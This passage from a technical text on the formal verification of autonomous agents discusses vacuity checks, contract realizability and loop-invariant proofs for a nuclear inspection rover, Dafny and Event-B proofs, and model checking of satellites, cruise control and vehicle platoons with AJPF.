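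The contradictory condition keeps the check from revealing a disagreement between the agent and the contract. Without that condition, the property would require the agent to eventually go to waypoint 1 after a successful move to the exit with no danger. The published agent would fail, because it stops at the exit after completing its mission. The contract likewise requires another round after each one, because it has no way of expressing that the mission is over. The requirements call for only one inspection of each waypoint, so the agent is probably right and the contract wrong.

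The agent's behaviour also differs from the contract at the start. The inspection guarantee requires the agent to inspect the door if nobody has inspected it, but the published agent's first goal is to inspect waypoint 1, and it sends the rover straight there. None of the properties checked with AJPF could detect this, because the inspection properties cover only waypoints 1 to 12.

### Detecting vacuous truth

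A property of the form "if $P$, then $Q$" is vacuously true when it passes only because $P$ never happens. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the standard example that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement, which is true of a system that never makes a request. Beatty and Bryant called this problem "antecedent failure" in 1994.

The property for waypoint 0 is vacuous for every agent, and the others can be vacuous for some agents. An agent that has no plans and never moves, for example, never believes that it is going anywhere, so it passes all 37 properties that begin with a move to a waypoint. It would also pass the remaining two, about orange and red danger, unless the test environment reported danger. The published agent does drive in the simulation, so its results aren't vacuous in this way, but the properties alone don't rule out a vacuous pass.

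A simple test for this kind of vacuity is to replace $Q$ with something that is always false. The property $\Box(P \Rightarrow \Diamond Q)$ then becomes

$$\Box\,\neg P$$

which says that $P$ never happens. If this also passes, the original result was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker returns an execution in which $P$ occurs, and the engineer can see for herself that the scenario includes the intended situation. The test needs no new tool, because AJPF can check $\Box\,\neg P$ like any other property. For the two properties about danger, it would also settle whether the scenario ever contained orange or red radiation.

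The general definition of vacuity covers more than the left-hand side. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues described in 2001 how a temporal formula can pass for the wrong reason and gave an efficient way to detect this. Under their definition, as stated in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula doesn't change whether the system satisfies the whole formula.

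This is useful for the Jackal because the danger conditions are also parts of the formula. For example, the next-waypoint property for waypoint 4 includes the condition that there is no red danger. Deleting that condition makes the property stricter, since it must then hold with or without danger. If the property still passes, the condition made no difference, probably because the scenario never contained red radiation at that point. In that case, the check did not test how the agent distinguishes a dangerous waypoint from a safe one. The engineer should then either add a red radiation reading to the test environment or report that the result covers only missions without one.

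Testing for vacuity takes a moderate amount of time. *LASA* (2025), a paper on generating security properties for chips, restates a theorem that bounds the time for the whole test by the time for one model-checking run multiplied by the length of the formula. The property for waypoint 4 contains six statements about beliefs, so a thorough test would take a handful of extra runs. Formulas in which the same part occurs several times can be harder to test. For CTL, a temporal logic that describes branching futures, this case has been proven co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on all such formulas. AJPF's properties use linear temporal logic, for which detecting vacuity under a more recent definition, trace vacuity, is in the same complexity class as model checking.

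According to *Bounded Loops*, vacuity detection has become a standard step in commercial model checkers. It finds properties that pass trivially in a given test environment. It can't find the clash between the inspection and exit guarantees, because that clash is in the contract and the checked properties no longer contain it.

### Checking that a contract can be met

To find a clash of this kind, an engineer has to check the contract before checking any agent. A weak form of this check looks for at least one permitted input with a correct output:

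$$\exists s\, \exists o \cdot \mathcal{A}(s) \wedge \mathcal{G}(s,o)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}(s,o)$ means that the output $o$ satisfies all the guarantees for the input $s$. The Jackal's contract passes, because a rover at an inspected waypoint with red radiation can correctly leave. What the engineer needs to know is whether every permitted input has a correct output:

$$\forall s \cdot \mathcal{A}(s) \Rightarrow \exists o \cdot \mathcal{G}(s,o)$$

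The contract fails this stronger condition. For systems that receive one input after another, the full requirement is called realizability. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) defines a contract as realizable if the system has a strategy that ensures the guarantee whenever the environment satisfies the assumption. The strategy may use past inputs but not future ones. For the Jackal, a single bad input is enough to show that no such strategy exists.

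The difference between the two checks has caused trouble in practice. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) describes an exercise in which student groups wrote formal contracts for components and used them to prove three safety requirements for the whole system. Every group completed the proofs, but one group's contract contained an error. AGREE, the tool they used, did not detect it because its consistency analysis tested only whether the guarantees could hold in some environment. The tool's developers concluded that they needed a realizability check, and they developed algorithms for it that handle integers and real numbers, which earlier methods did not allow.

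People other than students also write unrealizable contracts. *Machine-Checked Proofs For Realizability Checking Algorithms* (2015) reports that a new realizability check found previously unknown unrealizable component contracts in two large examples, a medical device and a flight control system.

*Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts using Skolemized Proofs of Realizability* (2016) has a small example with the same structure as the Jackal's clash. A component receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and outputs a truth value $z$. If $x \leq y$, $z$ must be true, and if $x \geq y$, $z$ must be false. When the numbers are equal, both rules apply, so no value of $z$ is correct. The contract avoids this by assuming $x \neq y$. *Towards Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts involving Infinite Theories* (2016) uses a similar contract and points out that it becomes unrealizable without the assumption.

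Changing the assumption is a poor remedy for the Jackal. To make the printed contract realizable, the new assumption would have to exclude all 51 impossible situations, including the start of the mission and every arrival at a waypoint that still needs inspection. The agent would then meet its contract but be responsible for almost nothing. In the extreme case, an assumption that no input satisfies makes any contract realizable, which is another case of vacuous truth. A realizability check therefore needs to be paired with a check that the assumption still permits the situations the designers care about.

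The assumption for the Jackal needs some additions. The contract describes the rover's position with a function that is true or false for each pair of coordinates, and the assumption allows it to be true for more than one pair. If it is true at two uninspected waypoints, the agent must inspect both with one command. The other components' contracts rule this out, but the agent's own contract should rule it out too. The contract also assigns a waypoint number to every pair of real numbers, including coordinates between waypoints. If those places have the number 0, the agent can satisfy the exit guarantee by sending the rover to almost any spot in the building.

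A realizable contract can still specify the wrong behaviour. Under the inspection requirements, the rover should inspect each waypoint as long as the radiation there is not high, where "high" means red. The contract and the AJPF properties send the rover to the exit for orange as well. After an orange reading at waypoint 4, the rover would continue to waypoint 5 under the requirements, but its mission would end under the contract. Treating orange as dangerous may be a sensible precaution, but only the people who set the requirements can decide that.

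## Proving the guarantee for every permitted input

A general proof uses variables where a scenario uses fixed values, so one argument covers every permitted input. The argument can be short for a program without loops. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote such a proof by hand for the Jackal's radiation sensor, using Hoare logic, a set of rules for working out what is true after each line of a program. The sensor's program stores the radiation level in a variable called *input* and compares it with the thresholds 120 and 250 to choose the colour.

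The proof that a level below 120 always produces green starts from that condition and follows it through the program. After the first line, *input* is below 120. The first branch sets the output to green. The other two branches run only if *input* is at least 120, which contradicts the condition, so they never run. The proof covers infinitely many levels without testing any of them. It also covers negative levels, which the sensor's contract excludes, so the program would output green if a broken sensor reported −5.

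The rescue rover's agent is harder to verify because its program has to loop through a goal set of unknown size. Nobody can follow a condition line by line through a loop without knowing how many times it will run. The usual solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after each pass.

### Keeping the hottest location so far

Suppose the program receives the goal set as a list of $n$ entries in any order. Entry $j$ has position $p_j$ and heat $h_j$, and the numbering starts at 0. Suppose also, for now, that the list has at least one entry and does not include the charging position. The following loop, written for this example rather than taken from the published agent, finds a hottest location:

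```
best := p[0]
top  := h[0]
k    := 1
while k < n
    if h[k] > top
        best := p[k]
        top  := h[k]
    k := k + 1
```

The variable $k$ counts the entries that the program has seen. The invariant is that the kept location is one of those entries, and that none of them is hotter:

$$\big(\exists j < k \cdot \textit{best} = p_j \wedge \textit{top} = h_j\big) \;\wedge\; \big(\forall j < k \cdot h_j \leq \textit{top}\big)$$

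It also includes the bounds $1 \leq k \leq n$. The proof has three parts.

At the start, $k$ is 1, so the program has read only entry 0. It has kept that entry's position and heat, and no entry is hotter than itself, so the invariant holds.

For the inductive step, assume that the invariant holds before the loop processes entry $k$. If $h_k$ is greater than *top*, the program keeps entry $k$ instead. That entry has now been seen, and every earlier entry has at most the old value of *top*, which is less than $h_k$. Otherwise, the program changes nothing. The kept location is still one it has seen, and entry $k$ isn't hotter. The invariant holds in both cases.

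The loop exits when $k$ is no longer less than $n$. Since $k$ never exceeds $n$, the two are then equal, so the program has checked the whole list. The invariant now means that *best* is in the goal set and that nothing in the goal set is hotter. The loop must exit, as the "eventually" in the contract requires, because $n - k$ falls by one on every pass and can't go below zero.

The complete agent sets $g$ to the charging position if the rover must recharge, and to *best* otherwise. In the first case, both lines of the guarantee hold. In the second, the first line follows from the invariant, and the second line holds because *best* comes from a list that doesn't include the charging position. The program also doesn't change the goal set or the recharge flag, as the contract requires.

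The proof does not depend on the number of entries, the size of the heats or the order of the list. It would fail at the step for an agent that adopts the first hot spot it receives and ignores the rest, because a hotter entry would make the second half of the invariant false. Sequences of inputs need no extra work, because the program resets all its variables for each goal set and earlier inputs can't affect the result. If it kept *top* from one goal set to the next, the proof would fail at the start, and a rover that had once seen heat 9 would ignore every cooler survivor afterwards.

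### A loop that starts from zero

A programmer might prefer to begin with default values and treat all entries alike:

```
best := chargePos
top  := 0
k    := 0
while k < n
    if h[k] > top
        best := p[k]
        top  := h[k]
    k := k + 1
```

With heats 8 and 5, in either order, this version picks the location with heat 8. It gives a correct answer on every map where at least one reading is above 0. If every reading is 0, no entry is strictly hotter than *top*, so the program keeps its default and sends the rover to the charger when the rover doesn't need to recharge. This violates the second line of the guarantee. The contract permits such readings if its natural numbers include 0, as they do in the Jackal's contract.

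Of the $10^{16}$ possible maps with four by four cells and heat levels from 0 to 9, only one exposes the fault. A million random maps would have about a one in ten billion chance of including it. An experienced tester would be much more likely to find it, because testers routinely try the lowest permitted value. A cold, empty building would also produce this input.

The proof fails at its first part because the invariant is false before the loop runs. At that point $k$ is 0, so the program has read no entries, and *best* cannot be an entry it has read. The engineer finds this problem without considering any particular map.

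A failed proof doesn't always mean that the program is wrong, though. The engineer may have chosen an invariant that doesn't suit the program, whereas a model checker that finds a fault returns an execution as evidence. Here she could try a weaker invariant, which adds the alternative that the program has seen only zeros and still has its default:

$$\textit{best} = \textit{chargePos} \wedge \textit{top} = 0 \wedge \forall j < k \cdot h_j = 0$$

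The invariant now holds at the start, because the alternative is true when the program has seen nothing. Each step preserves it, because another zero leaves the alternative true and the first reading above zero makes the original invariant true. But the alternative may still hold when the loop exits, and the guarantee doesn't follow from it. Among nonempty lists, this happens on exactly those where the program fails. The engineer can either correct the program or add the assumption that at least one location has a heat above 0.

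### Goal sets with no correct target

The correct version of the loop also needed two assumptions that the contract doesn't contain. The loop's first line reads entry 0, so the list can't be empty. The published contract's assumption is "true", which permits an empty goal set. If the goal set is empty and the rover doesn't need to recharge, the guarantee can't be met, because its second line forbids the charging position and its first line requires a member of the empty set.

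An empty goal set is a realistic input. In the inspection rover that Farrell and colleagues describe, the infrared component selects grid locations that are hotter than expected. On a floor with no unusually warm spots, it would select no locations.

The other assumption was that the list doesn't include the charging position. Suppose the charger has heat 9, the next hottest location has heat 7, and the rover doesn't need to recharge. The agent can't choose the charger, because the second line allows that only when a recharge is necessary. It can't choose the location with heat 7 either, because the first line requires a target at least as hot as everything in the goal set, including the charger. If another location also had heat 9, the agent could choose that one, so the problem arises only when the charger is hotter than every other location. Charging equipment gets warm, so this could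 well happen.

The weakest assumption that removes both problems is that a correct target exists:

$$\textit{recharge} \;\vee\; \exists p, h \cdot (p,h) \in \textit{GoalSet} \wedge p \neq \textit{chargePos}$$
$$\wedge\; \forall p_1, h_1 \cdot (p_1,h_1) \in \textit{GoalSet} \Rightarrow h \geq h_1$$

It also rules out an infinite goal set with ever higher heats, which has no hottest member. A designer would probably prefer a simpler, slightly stronger version: the goal set is finite, it never includes the charging position, and it has at least one entry unless the rover must recharge.

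Another component's contract, such as the heat sensor's, might guarantee these things, but a proof of the agent's contract can use only the agent's own assumption, so the assumption would have to include them too. To guarantee at least one hot spot, the sensor would also have to report a false one when the building is cold.

Changing the guarantee is the better repair. The agent could compare heats only among positions other than the charger and have an extra output, "no target", for an empty set. The designers would then have to decide what the rover does without a target, such as waiting, exploring or returning to the charger, and a proof can't determine which of these is best.

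### The Jackal's agent in Dafny

Luckcuck and colleagues wrote a second version of the Jackal's agent in Dafny and stated the contract alongside the code, as preconditions on the program's inputs and postconditions on its outputs. Dafny translates the program and its conditions into an intermediate language called Boogie, and Z3, an automatic theorem prover, then tries to prove the resulting statements. The programmer has to supply the loop invariants.

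The program receives a list of waypoints, the rover's current position, the colour of the radiation status and a flag for whether the wheels are ready. It returns a list of commands. Its preconditions require 13 waypoints with the numbers 0 to 12 and a current position in that range. The contract's assumption about the three colours needs no precondition, because the variable's type allows only those colours. There are four postconditions:

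1. If the wheels are not ready, the list of commands is empty.
2. If the wheels are ready, the rover is at a waypoint it has inspected and the radiation is green, the list contains a move to some waypoint.
3. If the wheels are ready and the rover is at a waypoint it has not inspected, the list contains a command to inspect that waypoint.
4. If the wheels are ready and the radiation is orange or red, the list contains a move to waypoint 0.

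The program builds its list in a loop with five invariants. One is that, after at least one pass, the list contains a move to waypoint 0 if the radiation is dangerous. Dafny normally requires a proof that a loop ends, so Luckcuck and colleagues added a time variable that rises by 20 on each pass and stops the loop at 200. They report that Dafny then proved everything automatically.

The result covers all colours and positions, including combinations that the scenario for AJPF may have lacked, but its four postconditions leave out part of the contract. The contract requires a rover that has safely inspected waypoint 4 to go to waypoint 5, but the postcondition allows a move to any waypoint on the list. On this point the general proof established less than the scenario check, whose property for waypoint 4 specifies waypoint 5. The postconditions also don't require the rover to go to the exit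 after waypoint 12. The program gets the next waypoint from a function that may well return the right number, but the agent's postconditions don't require it to.

Returning a list weakens the guarantees further. The contract has a single output, so a command to leave excludes every other command, but the Dafny postconditions require only that the right command appear anywhere in the list. If a program returned all 26 possible commands (13 inspections and 13 moves) whenever the wheels were ready, it would satisfy all four postconditions. On a red reading, its list would include the move to the door, but possibly after moves to 12 other places.

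Both weaknesses are straightforward to fix. The postcondition could name waypoint $i+1$, with waypoint 0 following the last one, and the postconditions could require the list to contain the right command and nothing else. The second change would bring back the conflict between inspecting and leaving, so the engineers would have to repair the contract first.

The flag for the wheels also changes the contract. The original has no such input and always requires a command, whereas the Dafny agent returns nothing when the wheels aren't ready. That is a sensible precaution, but it makes readiness an extra assumption for the other three guarantees.

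The proof also depends on two functions, *at* and *inspected*, which the printed program doesn't define. The postconditions apply to every waypoint for which *at* is true, but the program examines only its current position and the waypoints it moves to in the loop. If *at* were true for waypoint 3 while the current position was 7, the program could omit an inspection that the third postcondition requires. No precondition excludes this case, so the definitions of the two functions must exclude it.

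Fixing the number of waypoints at 13 gives up much of the advantage of a proof. If the rover is always at its stated position, the agent can receive 13 positions, three colours, two states of the wheels and $2^{13}$ patterns of inspected waypoints. That makes 638,976 inputs, few enough for a computer to test them all. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that the limit isn't necessary in Dafny, where every list is finite anyway. They could leave out the length, require the current position to be on the list, and make the function that chooses the next waypoint account for the list's size. One proof would then cover waypoint lists of any length.

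The two versions of the agent compare as follows:

| | GWENDOLEN agent checked with AJPF | Dafny agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | One fixed list | 13, though the limit could go |
| Radiation and inspection status | What the scenario produces | Every combination |
| After a safe inspection of waypoint 4 | The agent comes to believe it is going to waypoint 5 | The list contains a move to some waypoint |
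| Period covered | The whole mission, in the scenario | One call of the program |
| What runs on the robot | The program that AJPF checked | A version that somebody rewrites by hand |

The GWENDOLEN agent can run on the Jackal directly, through a software bridge to the robot's other components. The Dafny agent has no such bridge, so a programmer must rewrite the algorithm in a language such as Python or C++. Luckcuck and colleagues consider this fairly straightforward, based on an earlier project, but Dafny doesn't check the new version. A mistake such as typing ">" instead of "≥" could make the robot behave incorrectly even though the proof still holds for the Dafny version.

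### Proofs built from a tree of goals

Other researchers have tried to prove agents correct without first turning them into ordinary algorithms. A goal decomposition tree describes an agent as a main goal, the subgoals that achieve it, and so on down to single actions. Each goal has a satisfaction condition, which must be true for the agent to have achieved the goal. Operators such as "do this, then that" or "repeat this until the parent goal is achieved" connect the subgoals.

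For each operator there is a template that generates the statements to prove. Mermet, Simon and colleagues, in *Specifying, Verifying and Implementing a MAS*, give a small example with a variable $x$ that only the agent can change. The parent goal is to replace $x$ with $2x + 2$. The first subgoal adds 1 to $x$ and the second doubles the result. With $x_{\textit{tmp}}$ for the value in between and $x'$ for the final value, the main statement to prove is

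$$\big(x_{\textit{tmp}} = x + 1 \wedge x' = 2x_{\textit{tmp}}\big) \Rightarrow x' = 2x + 2$$

which is simple algebra. The proof of the parent goal uses only the satisfaction conditions of the subgoals and not how the agent achieves them. An engineer can therefore change one branch of the tree without proving all the others again.

They applied the method to two robots that clear garbage on Mars. The first robot searches a grid, picks up one piece of garbage at a time and takes it to the second robot, which burns it. Other researchers had already programmed these robots in AgentSpeak, a language for BDI agents, and model checked them on a five-by-five grid with two pieces of garbage. The proof by Mermet and colleagues covers grids of any size, any amount of garbage and any position of the second robot.

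Proving that a repeated action ends requires a quantity that shrinks, like $n - k$ in the loop above. The first robot may fail to grip a piece of garbage and keep trying, so the quantity is 3 minus the number of failed attempts. The proof relies on the third attempt always succeeding. The printed condition limits failures before an attempt rather than after it, which would allow a third failure and make one step of the proof false, but the surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear. If the real arm could fail four times in a row, the proof would no longer apply, and the robot might never pick up the garbage.

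The robots also share a cell, where the first drops garbage for the second to burn. The first robot must wait until this cell is empty, and the cell must stay empty from when the robot checks it until it drops its load. The tree includes a lock on the cell's contents to ensure this. Proving that the wait will end requires a separate argument that the second robot always finishes burning what it has.

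To write the proof, Mermet and colleagues had to settle details that the AgentSpeak version had left open, including how the robot moves to the next cell, what it does at the end of the grid and whether a cell can hold two pieces of garbage. One proof failed because their first design did not ensure that the second robot had empty hands before it picked up a new piece. They corrected the design before anyone had written a program. A model checker might have found the same mistake, but it would have needed a complete implementation.

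The effort was moderate for such a small problem. The first robot's tree has 30 nodes, while the AgentSpeak version has nine plans. The tree has 13 nodes if we leave out the action details that the AgentSpeak version doesn't specify. The method was not yet connected to a theorem prover, but Mermet and colleagues expected an existing one to prove most of the statements automatically, with a person helping on a small percentage. No algorithm can decide every statement in first-order logic, the logic with "for all" and "there exists", so the general problem has no complete solution.

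*Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees* (Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini, 2008) describes how to get from the proved design to a running program. Its method generates an automaton, a simple machine of states and transitions, which can then be translated into code in an ordinary programming language. The paper defines mathematically how a tree behaves and uses that definition to justify both the proof templates and the automaton. The method avoids the rewriting by hand that the Dafny agent needs, provided that the final translation into code is correct.

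The 2008 version also handles actions that may fail. Each action has a precondition, a result if it succeeds and a result if it fails. For a move one cell to the right, the precondition is that the robot isn't in the last column. Success increases $x$ by 1, and failure leaves the robot where it was. A proof has to cover both outcomes, but it can't show that these descriptions fit the real robot. If a wheel slipped and the robot moved only half a cell, neither result would be correct.

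If a statement is too hard to prove, the engineer can still generate the automaton and model check it, but the result will cover only particular grids, not all of them.

Some proof methods for other kinds of agent program can't express the rover's contract in general form. According to Mermet and colleagues, the proof methods for the agent language GOAL and for PROSOCS, a system whose agents follow rules for breaking down goals, work only with propositional logic. That logic has no variables that range over locations, so an engineer would have to write out "no location is hotter than the target" separately for every location and heat, as she would for AJPF. The proof would again cover only a fixed map.

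### A planner for grids of any size

Luckcuck and colleagues describe an earlier study, which some of them took part in, that used both kinds of check on the same inspection rover. The researchers first wrote the rover's requirements as contracts for a model checker and attached them to a model in Simulink, a program for designing control systems. The model checker couldn't verify the planner's requirements on grids larger than four by four.

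If each cell is either free or blocked, a four-by-four map has 65,536 possible layouts and a five-by-five map has about 33.6 million, before counting the possible starting points, targets and routes. A model checker does not have to try them one at a time, but the problem it has to solve still grows quickly as the map gets larger.

The researchers then used Event-B to prove the planner's requirements for grids of any size. An Event-B model consists of variables, events that change them and invariants that must always hold. The engineer proves that the invariants are true at the start and that every event preserves them, following the same pattern as the proof of the loop. The size of the grid can remain an unknown constant throughout. Farrell and colleagues report that Rodin, the tool for Event-B, proves most of the necessary statements automatically, though a person may need to help with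 some.

However, the proof applied to a simplified planner, not the Simulink model. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that this may have sacrificed some accuracy.

A related Event-B model by Cardoso and colleagues leaves out the planning algorithm. It represents the planner as an event that adds a plan, and the event's conditions include the requirements from the planner's contract, such as that the plan avoids obstacles and that each step leads to an adjacent cell. The event therefore can't add a plan that breaks these requirements, but the proof would still hold if a real planner produced plans that went through walls.

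In Event-B, an engineer can use refinement to bring the model closer to the planner that will run on the rover. She adds detail in stages and proves at each stage that the more detailed model does only what the previous one allowed. To reach the planner itself, she would have to continue until the model described the search for a route, with new statements to prove at each stage.

The researchers also had to translate by hand when moving from one tool to the other. They wrote the rover's 28 requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured English into temporal logic. Farrell and colleagues note that FRET can translate its requirements automatically for the model checker but not for Event-B. FRET also doesn't support "for all" and "there exists", so in seven requirements the researchers used auxiliary variables in place of these phrases and filled in the meaning later. Each of these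 steps could introduce a difference between the requirement and the property that is proved.

Together, the two results cover the detailed model on small grids and the simplified planner on all grids. A mistake in the Simulink planner that appears only on grids of five by five or larger could therefore go undetected.

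## Widening the scenarios until they cover every input

A model checker can cover far more than a few hand-written maps before anyone needs to write a general proof. An engineer can start by letting the test environment report anything the agent can perceive, in any combination. This still leaves infinitely many heat values and no limit on the number of locations. A finite set of scenarios can cover those too, but only if the agent's program uses heats and locations in certain ways.

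### A test environment that reports anything

An agent with $n$ percepts, each either present or absent, can receive $2^n$ combinations at each step. Dennis's agent, which can perceive an obstacle and a path, has four combinations, while an agent with ten percepts would have 1,024. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) describe how to build a test environment that produces every combination. They read the code that converts sensor data into percepts, list every percept it can send, and have the environment pick a random combination each time the agent acts. AJPF then explores all the combinations in every order.

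Such an environment has no map or physics. After the agent sends a robot to a square, the next report may be that it arrived, that it didn't, or something unrelated. The engineers don't have to predict how the world behaves, and a reader can see what the check covered from the list of percepts, without studying a simulator. Dennis and colleagues still make one simplification, which is to treat the agent's reasoning as instantaneous. The percepts therefore change only when the agent acts, and the check doesn't cover a report that arrives halfway through a decision.

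In the Jackal's check, an environment of this kind would have supplied the missing case, a report of danger between the rover's arrival at waypoint 4 and its departure. The engineers could then have changed the right-hand side of that waypoint's property to

$$\Diamond\big(B\,\textit{going}(5) \vee B\,\textit{danger\_red} \vee B\,\textit{danger\_orange}\big)$$

and the check would have covered contaminated waypoints as well.

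Dennis and colleagues' first example is a small robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a buried person. Its only percept is whether it can see a human in its current square. AJPF verified that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. It also verified that a robot that never sees a human eventually believes it has been in each of the nine squares. The engineers had to write out this second property square by square.

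Their second example is a program that controls satellites in low Earth orbit. It moves each satellite to its place in a formation and switches to a spare fuel line if a thruster breaks. Before model checking the program, the team had run it in simulation and on laboratory hardware, with deliberate faults. AJPF still found sequences of events that the program couldn't handle. In one, a report of a newly broken thruster arrived after the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster broke again after a successful repair. The programmers added plans for these cases.

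| What AJPF verified | What the environment could report | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite reaches the middle position if planning and flying succeed | A plan, arrival | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if fuel line changes also succeed and no breakdown forces an abort | The same, and a broken $x$ thruster | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If planning succeeds, the satellite holds its position or believes that a thruster is broken | The same, and breakdowns in all three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
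| The lead satellite comes to believe that the others are in a line, if they all respond | Messages from four satellites | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| After a square formation, the leader comes to believe that they are in a line, if they all respond | Messages from four satellites | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Even these environments left out some inputs. The program has eight names for positions, but the checks of a single satellite used only the middle one because checking every combination would have taken too long, partly because AJPF is slow. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites an earlier comparison in which AJPF took nine hours to verify a property that the model checker SPIN verified in 65 seconds.

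The rescue rover has far more percepts than the satellites. A four-by-four map with 10 heat levels needs one percept for each combination of cell and level, or 160 in all. These can be true or false in $2^{160}$ combinations, about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$. Most of these are contradictory, for example because they put the same cell at both heat 5 and heat 8, but even the $10^{16}$ with exactly one level per cell are too many to cover.

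### Impossible inputs and false alarms

A random environment usually over-approximates the real one, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the real environment and many others. Let $R$ be the set of executions possible in the real environment and $E$ the set possible in the test environment. If $R \subseteq E$ and every execution in $E$ satisfies a property, then every execution in $R$ satisfies it too. A successful check therefore also holds for the real machine, however crude the test environment is.

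This works only for properties that must hold in every execution. "The rover can reach the charger" means that some execution reaches the charger, and the only ones that do may be in $E$ but not in $R$. Failures don't necessarily carry over either. A counterexample may be an execution that could never happen, so the engineer has to check whether each one is a false alarm.

Properties with "eventually" are especially prone to false alarms, because a random environment may withhold a report forever. The satellite never reaches its position in an execution where nobody answers its requests for a plan. Dennis and colleagues dealt with this by adding assumptions to the property:

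$$\textit{PlanningSucceeds} \wedge \textit{PlanExecutionSucceeds} \Rightarrow \Diamond B\,\textit{maintaining}(\textit{middle})$$

The first assumption is that whenever the agent requests a plan for the middle position, it eventually believes it has one. The second is that whenever it carries out the plan, it eventually believes it has arrived. The result now depends on both assumptions, but they are stated explicitly in the property. AJPF has to convert each property into an automaton, however, and longer properties make this harder. With repair conditions for all three thrusters, the automaton was too large to build in a reasonable time, so the second check in the table allows only the $x$ thruster to break.

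Engineers can instead build the assumptions into the environment so that it never produces the unwanted combinations, which makes the search smaller. Dennis compares two environments for a cruise control agent with four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. The unrestricted environment can produce all 16 combinations. The restricted one assumes that the driver never presses both pedals and accelerates only when it is safe, which leaves 10.

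The property was that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. AJPF needed 4,906 states and 32 minutes 17 seconds in the unrestricted environment, compared with 1,677 states and 8 minutes 22 seconds in the restricted one.

But the restricted check can miss real faults. The agent originally overrode drivers who tried to accelerate when it was unsafe. When the researchers removed this protection, the program violated the property in the unrestricted environment but still passed in the restricted one, which contained no such drivers. They then ran the faulty program in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time. They had generated a runtime monitor from the same description of the assumptions as the restricted environment, and it raised a warning. This warning indicates that the earlier result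 no longer applies, but doesn't make the car brake.

It can be hard to judge whether an input is impossible. Dennis and colleagues earlier verified that a cruise control agent accelerates only if it believes the car is a safe distance from the one in front. Their environment could report that the driver was braking and accelerating at once. They point out that a faulty sensor might send this report, so it may not be a false alarm. A driver pressing both pedals would also produce it.

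### A platoon of vehicles

Over-approximation also lets engineers check one agent at a time in a system with several. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) uses it for a platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle with a human driver. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader orders the vehicle behind the intended place to drop back, waits for enough space, and sends an agreement. The driver of the joining vehicle then changes lane.

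AJPF was too slow to check all the agents together, and it can't handle deadlines. Kamali and colleagues therefore split the requirements into $\varphi_a$, about the agents' beliefs, goals and actions, and $\varphi_t$, about timing. No requirement may mix the two, for example by setting a deadline for acquiring a belief.

For vehicle $i$, let $A_i$ be the agent's program and $V_i$ a model, with clocks, of the vehicle's controls and surroundings. $\textit{Comms}_{i,i+1}$ is a model of the messages between neighbouring vehicles. A prime marks a simplified version. $V'_i$ and $\textit{Comms}'_{i,i+1}$ have no clocks and over-approximate the inputs that the agent can receive. $A'_i$ has no beliefs or goals and keeps only the agent's pattern of inputs and outputs. In Trélat's statement of the theorem, the two premises are

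$$V'_i \parallel A_i \parallel \textit{Comms}'_{i,i+1} \models \varphi_a \quad \text{for each agent } i$$
$$V_1 \parallel A'_1 \parallel \textit{Comms}_{1,2} \parallel \dots \parallel V_n \parallel A'_n \models \varphi_t$$

where $\parallel$ joins components that run together and $\models$ means "satisfies". If both premises hold, the full system, with the original version of every component, satisfies $\varphi_a \wedge \varphi_t$. (Trélat's first premise leaves out the last vehicle, which has no vehicle behind it to exchange messages with. Its agent also needs a check, using the link to the vehicle in front.)

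An agent that behaves correctly whatever reports and messages it receives will also behave correctly when they come from the real vehicles, so the full system satisfies $\varphi_a$. The proof assumes that each $A'_i$ has the same timing as the program it replaces, so $\varphi_t$ still holds when the original programs are put back.

With AJPF, the researchers showed that a vehicle with the goal of joining never starts to join unless it believes it has the leader's agreement. With Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, they showed that by the time a vehicle receives an agreement, the vehicle that has to make room has done so. Together, these results mean that no vehicle starts to join before there is a space for it.

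The timing part is less secure because it needs a faithful model of the agent, not just a generous one. Dennis mentions that the simplified agents omit edge cases such as an agreement that nobody requested. If the real program reacts differently in one of those cases, $A'_i$ lacks a behaviour that $A_i$ has, and the Uppaal result may not carry over. The later journal version, *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), also assumes that the vehicle controls and their interactions with the environment are correct. The researchers used simulation and real-world tests to look for errors in their models. The second premise also fixes the number of vehicles $n$, so a longer platoon needs another Uppaal check unless a further argument covers it.

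### When only the order of the heats matters

The rover's heats have no upper limit, so no finite test environment can report them all. But their exact values may not matter. The names of plans posed a similar problem in the satellite program, because other software generates them during the mission. The agent passes each name on without examining it, so Dennis and colleagues used a single placeholder, "plan", in every check. Computer scientists call such programs data-independent. Pierre Wolper showed in 1986 that a few distinct values can stand for infinitely many in these programs.

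The rover's agent can't ignore the heats, but suppose it only compares them with each other and copies positions without examining them. If one input has three locations with heats 8, 5 and 5, and another has three with heats 90, 12 and 12, every comparison gives the same result for both, so the program takes the same branches and picks the same location. The guarantee also depends only on how the heats compare, so this choice is either right for both inputs or wrong for both. One input can therefore represent every other input whose heats have the same order and the same ties.

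Three locations have 13 possible orderings:

| Ordering | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hot | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Two tied for hottest | 2, 2, 1 | 3 |
| Two tied for coolest | 2, 1, 1 | 3 |
| All different | 3, 2, 1 | 6 |

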